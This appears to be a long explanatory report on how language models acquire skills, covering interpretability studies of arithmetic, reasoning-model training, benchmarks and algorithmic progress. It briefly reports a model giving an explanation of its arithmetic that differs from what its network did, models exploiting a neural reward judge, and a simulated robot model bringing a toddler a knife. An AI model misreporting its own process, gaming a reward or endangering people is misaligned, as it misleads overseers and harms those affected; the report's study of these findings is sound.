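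The right answer makes all five cosines equal to 1. A wrong answer may bring one of them close to 1, but not all five. If c is 8 too high, for instance, the cosine is 0.998 for k = 14 but −0.99 for k = 35. As a check, the researchers removed each circle's contribution to the output in turn, and the loss rose sharply every time. When they removed everything except the five circles, the loss fell by 70 percent.

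The network was changing gradually before the jump in accuracy. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. That accuracy rose only after about 9,400 passes, when training was removing the memorised answers. A penalty on large parameters drove this change, and without it or a similar restriction the network never stopped memorising.

This is very close to the mechanism Branwen had proposed for language models, in which a procedure replaces a table of sums. It shows that a Transformer can learn such a procedure from examples. But the procedure is general only in that it works for every pair of numbers below 113. The network also trained on a single task, with thousands of passes through the data, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its training data.

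### The board inside an Othello model

In the board game Othello, players capture lines of their opponent's pieces by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style model that learned to continue lists of Othello moves with legal ones. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could recover the position from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed accordingly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model used a simple code that marked each square as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

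This seemed to be strong evidence that predicting sequences can teach a model how the world behind them works. But in 2024, other researchers examined how the model computes the state of the board and found many local rules. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also had a compact general method, but they thought a collection of local rules was more likely.

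The two findings are compatible, because the model represents the board internally and uses local rules to fill it in.

Local rules may be close to the best a Transformer can do here. A person updates the board after every move, but a Transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't repeat a calculation once per move through a long game.

A chess network provides better evidence of a procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that the network represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. So it looks ahead at least some of the time, though it was trained only on chess.

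### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues found no such procedure in the four language models they studied. The models did arithmetic with what the paper calls a "bag of heuristics". In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation, and 91 percent of these matched a simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the probability of the answers that fit it, and the model gives an answer such as 158 because it fits many rules at once.

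Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall further. The researchers also followed the model Pythia through training and found that the rules built up gradually, with nothing like the switch in Nanda's network. Arithmetic depended on these rules at every stage the researchers examined.

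These models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily use the school method of adding digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model reading single digits might work differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found a rule of thumb for digits too. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to predict each carry before it reaches the digits that cause it, and the models in the study looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, looking one digit ahead shows that the middle digits add up to 9, which suggests that the answer starts with 3. But 7 + 5 carries into the middle column, which then carries too, so the answer is 402.

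With random digits, the middle pair adds up to 9 in 10 percent of sums, and the last pair carries in 45 percent of those, so always guessing no carry would give the wrong first digit in fewer than one sum in twenty. The rule does well on sums of two numbers but much worse on sums of several, where such chains of carries are more common.

### Narrow parts with many uses

A rule can compute something narrow and still be useful in many places. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such a rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute network from 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret. A feature might represent Texas, or a sum that ends in 5. The researchers traced which features influenced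 which others, then tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's explanation can therefore differ from what the network did, which is a problem for attempts like Arkoudas's to judge GPT-4's reasoning partly by its explanations.

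The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement beginning at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, founded in 1960, came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule covers only one pair of digits, but the model applied it wherever the text required that sum.

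Claude also combined facts. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Alongside this two-step reasoning, Claude used a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. This worked only when they made the new features several times stronger than normal. The model also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that larger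 models reuse more of what they learn. Shared features like these would help explain how GPT-4 did so well on MMLU in Latvian and Swahili.

The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it published the successes. These cases show that shared and multi-step mechanisms exist in a commercial model, but not that these mechanisms produce most of its answers.

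### August plus six

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer case of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The model tended to answer "February" when the researchers copied the activations for 6 + 8 into a question about months, and 14 when they copied activations from the August question into an ordinary sum.

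The model's addition depends largely on 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 percent. When the model gave the wrong month, the general addition step had sometimes worked and the conversion of the sum to a month had failed. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations produced the right sum in 63 percent of trials.

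This is nearly the same model in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics, and the two descriptions are more compatible than they sound. The 28 neurons form groups that track the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10 and so on. For a sum of 14, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Each group alone looks like a rule of thumb, but together with groups for larger divisors they identify the sum. Whether to call this one procedure or several rules that work together is partly a matter of taste.

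Nikankin and colleagues found evidence against a single calculator for all arithmetic, since about 45 percent of the neurons important to each operation served only that operation. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, their account for general readers, reports that some experiments needed activations many times larger than normal, so the explanation is incomplete.

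### How many small skills can produce a smooth curve

Many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth average, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of the loss curve on this idea. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of "quanta", which are indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge that a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum follows a power law:

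p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

If every missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss whenever a text requires it, the reducible loss of a model with the first n quanta is approximately proportional to n^(−α).

For example, let α be 1, so the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first and the tenth a hundredth as often. Let the loss be 1 when the model lacks the skill it needs and 0 when it has it.

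| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tasks that need the tenth skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0 |

The average falls steadily, by close to half with each doubling in the later rows, while the tenth skill appears all at once. Real models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia models, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 6 percent.

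On this theory, scale alone can give a model thousands of separate skills, and the test scores would still show a general factor. The theory reconciles smooth curves with separate skills, but it leaves open how general each skill is. A quantum can be one fact or a whole algorithm, and addition in every base might be one quantum or dozens.

### How well the theory has done

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task fairly suddenly, and mostly learned the common ones before the rare ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to suit it.

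The theory was harder to fit to language. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of just one, which the theory can explain only by assuming that most predictions draw on several quanta. To look for these quanta, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that the sizes of the groups would fall with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The measurement is consistent with the predicted slope, but also with many others. They admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

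Later work gives the theory mixed support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that the average loss can hide sudden improvements on particular groups of examples, as the theory predicts. It also cites evidence that models learn simple tasks before the tasks that combine them, whereas Michaud and colleagues treated the quanta as independent.

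*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why larger models need more text. The number of parameters limits how many skills a model can hold. The amount of distinct text limits how many rare skills it can learn, and training on the same text again doesn't add new ones.

### Combining skills

A model can do far more with a set of skills if it can combine them. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal assume that predicting a piece of text usually takes several basic skills at once. They argue that as models grow, they get better at combining skills as well as at the individual skills.

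There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills from 1,000. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about seven for each set of four, so a model that handles most of these sets can't have learned each one from examples. Such a model would be able to solve a great many new problems with a limited stock of techniques.

Claude's route from Dallas to Austin and Llama's sums with months are small examples of such combinations. Combinations can also fail. Llama often got the right sum but named the wrong month. GPT-4's trouble with base-9 addition looks similar, because it could add and could mostly count in base 9, but often failed to do both together. A theory of combination has to explain these failures too.

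### From small models to GPT-4

Some findings from small networks carry over to larger ones. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that language models add with a form of the circle method that Nanda and colleagues had found in their one-layer network. Nanda's network used five circles suited to its limit of 113, while Llama's circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so these heuristics don't seem to disappear quickly as models grow.

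The evidence for the quantization model is harder to extend to larger networks. The Pythia model used to search for quanta had 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. GPT-3 had roughly 9,000 times as many. Outsiders couldn't run any of these experiments on GPT-4 because OpenAI never released its parameters.

Most of the arithmetic experiments also studied answers that a model gave without written steps. But a model can write out a long addition column by column, and this method may work for numbers of almost any length, even if the model adds the digits in each column by rules of thumb.

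## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026: one method with wide effects

A language model can do longer calculations by writing out the steps than by answering directly. GPT-4 probably learned to do this mainly from human text, which contains many finished solutions but few of the false starts that came before them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that had also learned from its own successes and failures. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported large gains in mathematics, programming and science.

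Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is the strongest candidate for a single trick since GPT-4, because one identifiable change raised many scores at once.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI kept o1's training secret and hid its full chains of thought from users, partly to protect its lead. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a simpler version, R1-Zero, which it trained directly from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 without showing it any worked solutions. The training repeated this loop:

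1. The model answers 32 questions from fields such as mathematics, programming and logic, 16 times each. The prompt asks only for some reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program compares each maths answer with the known solution, or runs the code on test cases. A correct result earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
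3. For each question, the program works out how much better or worse each response did than the other 15.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the better responses more probable and those of the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and all 16 have the correct format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect on the model. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

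Two safeguards stop the model from changing too fast. One limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its value when the model wrote the response. The other is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The program never checked the reasoning itself. But responses grew longer throughout training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Presumably this was because such responses more often ended in the right answer. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million responses.

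### Scores before and after

R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. Even if DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data included some of the questions, that can't explain the rise, because the model had already been trained on that data when it scored 15.6 percent.

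The table compares o1 with GPT-4o. The percentages are based on one attempt per question. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MMMU contains questions about images.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
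| MMMU | 69.1% | 78.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The original GPT-4 had been near the bottom of the field on Codeforces, while o1 reached the 89th percentile. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o isolates the method's effect less well than DeepSeek's comparison does. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which pretrained model o1 started from, so some of the gain may have come from a better pretrained model.

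### Was it one trick?

DeepSeek's result is one of the best examples in mathematics of a large gain from a single method. DeepSeek started with one pretrained model and added only one kind of training, which is close to an ablation, and the AIME score rose by 62 points. The exact form of the algorithm also seems to matter little. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six versions on the same maths problems and found only slight differences.

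Still, the loop works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a 15.6 percent chance of solving a problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right 93 percent of the time. With a 0.1 percent chance, that happens less than 2 percent of the time, so nearly every group of answers is useless for training. A model as weak as GPT-2 could have trained on contest problems for a very long time without learning much. The method therefore depended on earlier pretraining gains, whatever had caused them.

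The developer also needs a large supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard and have answers that a program can check. DeepSeek considered using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, but had found that models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes. A program can't check whether a legal argument or a novel is good, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the method as fundamentally limited to checkable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming.

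Long training runs can also go wrong. DeepSeek reported that setting the limit on updates too low made the model worse, while setting it too high could make training unstable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes keeping a small model improving over a long run by setting separate limits for raising and lowering probabilities, choosing questions that still gave a useful signal, controlling the drift penalty and periodically resetting the reference copy. These are the kind of small improvements that Altman described in 2023, though they served mainly to keep one large idea, reinforcement learning, working.

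R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek needed more changes to turn it into a product. The company started again with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it next trained the model on about 800,000 selected responses, including many on subjects other than reasoning. A final stage added rewards based on preferences between responses. The finished R1 got 79.8 percent on the AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. So one method, reinforcement learning, produced nearly all of the gain in contest mathematics, and the later stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use.

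The idea also gave developers something new to scale. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with the compute used in reinforcement learning and for each answer. As with the Transformer, the effect of the trick is hard to separate from the effect of the added compute. The idea also spread quickly, as the Transformer had. OpenAI's secrecy delayed a published equivalent by only four months, which fits the view that a single powerful idea is easy to rediscover.

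### What the base model could already do

A model that gets 78 percent instead of 16 may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart by giving base models, which have not had the reinforcement learning, many more attempts. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p each time, then for that problem

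pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, suppose that out of 100 problems, the base model has a 30 percent chance of solving each of 40 problems, a 2 percent chance on each of another 50, and no chance on the last 10. After training, its chance rises to 90 percent on each of the first 40 and to 40 percent on each of 30 of the next 50, but it never solves the remaining 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
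|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 48% |
| 4 | 34% | 66% |
| 16 | 54% | 70% |
| 64 | 76% | 70% |
| 256 | 90% | 70% |

The trained model does far better when each model gets one attempt. But the base model overtakes it as the number of attempts grows, because training made common solutions more likely and removed some rare ones.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts. On the AIME, the base model had at least one correct attempt at almost every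 problem that the trained models solved.

A base model might sometimes reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer as a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and argues that training promotes correct reasoning. But luck can't explain most of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming tasks, where code hardly ever passes a full set of tests by chance.

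*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems chosen because a small model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29, and its single attempts succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average. The paper also found that much of the gain from short training came from putting the answer in the required format.

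### Longer training and new solutions

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond its base. The 2026 study of the 29 problems suggests it can, though only modestly. When the researchers resumed training that seemed to have stalled and ran it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, even when they ignored formatting in scoring.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more dramatic result on a family of artificial programming puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter model fully solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. Rewarding only complete solutions would have taught the model nothing at the start, so the researchers first gave credit for partly correct programs. The paper also cites earlier work in which prolonged training helped with letter-grid puzzles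 that the base model had done poorly on.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Fairly short training on ordinary maths problems mostly makes existing skills more reliable, but training can add a new skill if the problems lead up to it gradually and the run is long enough. Yue and colleagues also found that a small model can gain new skills by training on the written reasoning of a stronger one, which raised its score at every number of attempts they tested.

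Even if training only made a model more reliable, that could matter a great deal for long tasks, where errors build up. If training raised a model's chance of getting each part of a ten-part proof right from 20 to 90 percent, the model would go from almost never finishing the proof to finishing it about a third of the time. Few people would say the base model already had this ability, although it could sometimes do each part. Yue and colleagues tested problems with fairly short solutions, where this effect is small.

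Repeated attempts are also useful only if someone can recognise the right one. OpenAI gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. Contest software can check that many programs automatically, but a doctor can't test 10,000 diagnoses on a patient.

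### Gains outside mathematics and code

o1 improved on GPT-4o in many subjects, but by uneven amounts. GPT-4o did about equally well in physics and biology, but o1 gained 33 points in physics and fewer than 8 in biology. Physics questions usually need more calculation, while biology questions are more likely to depend on recalling a particular fact. On MMLU, o1 improved in 54 of 57 subjects, though the average rose by less than three points.

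OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1. They strongly preferred o1's answers in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. DeepSeek reported a similar limit in R1-Zero, which was weak at writing and at answering general questions, so the company had to train for those separately. That extra training would have been less necessary if the method had produced a completely general skill.

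Neither company published results for a model trained only on mathematics and then tested on unrelated subjects. In *Scaling Up RL*, a small model trained on a broad mix of tasks improved by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 25.1 percent in science and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles, and it remained competitive with specialist models. This shows that one model can improve in many subjects together, but not that progress in one subject caused progress in another.

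*RL Grokking Recipe* provides a better test because it controlled what the model had practised. The model could often handle new puzzles from the same family and new combinations of skills it had learned, but it did much worse when a puzzle needed a different kind of solution. This resembles the evidence from earlier models, which could combine familiar parts but were worse at changing their approach. However, o1's gains on McCoy and colleagues' rare ciphers and odd acronyms suggest that its training taught it to work more carefully in general.

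### ARC-AGI

The software engineer François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve problems it has not practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and most people find them manageable.

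Models of GPT-4's generation did very badly. The second version of the benchmark, from 2025, has more complex rules.

| Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | About 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, early version, December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | The same, with about 172 times the compute | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, released version, 2025 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry, 2025 | 24% |
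| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | 83.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 85.0% |

TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2* lists the two scores from 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest entry. The entry's makers had to work within a strict compute limit, so it isn't directly comparable with the large commercial models.

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 on the ARC puzzles is probably the best sign that reasoning models had gained something GPT-4 lacked. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't recall the answer. But OpenAI had trained the early o3 on many of the public practice puzzles, and the highest score took a huge amount of computation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now excludes systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

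The fall to 3 percent on the second version shows how narrow o3's new skill still was, since the format had hardly changed. A year later, newer models had closed that gap as well. This could mean that they reason more generally, or that developers had trained them on many similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that reasoning models still depend on how well their training covers a field, and that this has created new forms of contamination. The benchmark's third version replaces the grid pairs with interactive games in which the player has to discover both the goal and the rules.

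### New mathematics in 2026

Testing a model on open problems in mathematics avoids contamination, because nobody has written down the answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which someone colours a set of points. Lines join some of the points, and each line has a rule by which the colour of one end determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by colouring one point and following the lines. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. With enough colours, it would then be NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 percent can. The conjecture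 implies that for many practical optimization problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless P equals NP.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information that such proofs use to test a colouring. Researchers had normally tried two other codes, so the model didn't find the proof by filling in the last step of a known plan.

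This is far stronger evidence than any exam score that a language model can solve problems unlike those in its training data. Techniques for familiar questions would be enough only if they were general enough to combine into a construction that specialists had missed for 24 years. The proof also comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so readers don't have to judge it by how convincing it sounds.

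The result is weaker evidence of ability outside mathematics. Proofs that a computer can check are ideal for reinforcement learning and for repeated attempts, since Lean can reject thousands of failures. One success therefore doesn't show how often the model succeeds. When OpenAI announced an earlier batch of ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that a sign error in the October batch led OpenAI to withdraw three papers and correct 14 the next day.

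Moshkovitz also found the proof so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and many of its citations were irrelevant. A mathematician who can invent such a construction can usually explain it at least tolerably. The model was much better at finding proofs than at presenting them, as one would expect if training rewarded only a correct result.

People were making progress on the same question. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Huxiu identifies them as Dor Minzer of MIT and two of his students, and describes their result as a weaker relative of the conjecture. The model also had decades of human work on related problems to build on.

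A second result came from people outside the laboratories using a released model. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the smallest possible total length or cost of links, as when joining a group of towns with the least cable. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that finding such an algorithm had been a huge open problem for decades. The three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then checked and simplified its work.

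The improvement is tiny in practice. The best earlier method without random choices was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network anyone could build, and a randomised method had already reached linear time. But many experts had tried to remove that factor, so its small size doesn't mean the problem was easy. The result shows that the model could supply original ideas for a well-defined problem that people had chosen, but not that it could judge which problems were worth solving or do equally well where success is harder to define.

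Aaronson also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day that month, apparently using similar techniques. The conjecture is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. Separate models from two companies had reached the same level, so this ability can't depend on a trick that only one company knows.

### Controlling a humanoid robot

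Controlling a robot is much further from a language model's usual work than proving a theorem is. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano and carrying a box to a shelf. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then had one attempt in each of ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

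GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra was perfect at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

This range is surprising for a model best known for its results in mathematics and software. It is also a simple case of learning from experience, since the model used its notes from practice in unfamiliar rooms. The original GPT-4 could not have been scored comparably on such a task, and the most physical thing in its demonstrations was a photograph of a notebook.

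However, the models acted by writing and running code, so part of the robot's success reflects programming ability applied in a new setting. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* also found that results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that could already move the robot. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to rule out practice with simulated robots.

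Other tests confirm both the progress and the gaps. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models take the first two places in a ranking of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robot control, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first with written descriptions and then with a simulated robot that the models controlled. The models nearly always acted safely in the written tests, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke failures, so such mistakes would be rarer in ordinary use.

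## What produced the training gains: studies from 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems came too late to explain GPT-4, whose exam results seemed to come mainly from pretraining. To find out what had improved pretraining, some researchers fitted curves to the published results of hundreds of other models, and others retrained old designs to see how much worse they performed.

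### Compute and better methods since 2012

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They started from a formula that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so one term is the error from too small a model and the other is the error from too little text. Ho and colleagues then treat N and D as growing by a fixed percentage each year, even if the real numbers stay the same. A billion parameters in 2020 might then count for as much as several billion in 2015. The growth rate that best fits the data shows how fast methods improved.

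In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, though anything from 4.5 to 14.3 months was plausible. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while compute itself grew about a million times. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings. Methods contributed about 14 doublings and compute about 20, so compute supplied nearly 60 percent of the total doublings.

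They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one particular model to another. This technique from game theory averages a factor's effect over every order in which one could add the factors. PaLM's school maths scores illustrate this. Making the model larger added 13 points without chain of thought and 52.8 points with it, so scale is credited with the average, 32.9 points. Chain of thought lowered the small model's score by 0.8 points and raised the large one's by 39, so it is credited with 19.1. The two shares add up to the full 52-point gain.

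By this measure, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains, depending on the models compared. Better methods accounted for 33 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to an early Transformer from 2018, but only 7 percent of the improvement from that Transformer to GPT-3.

The study can't separate the effect of better training text from that of better use of the same text, and it provides little evidence about individual ideas. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, but those with the most compute may also have had the best methods, which would make the effects of compute and methods hard to separate. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that this objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", since the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower.

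### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements individually. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with modern components, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling activations before each operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
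| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | The usual formula | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

No single change helped as much as doubling the compute. The baseline for the combined comparison was an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but the modern Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM was only a factor of 7.9.

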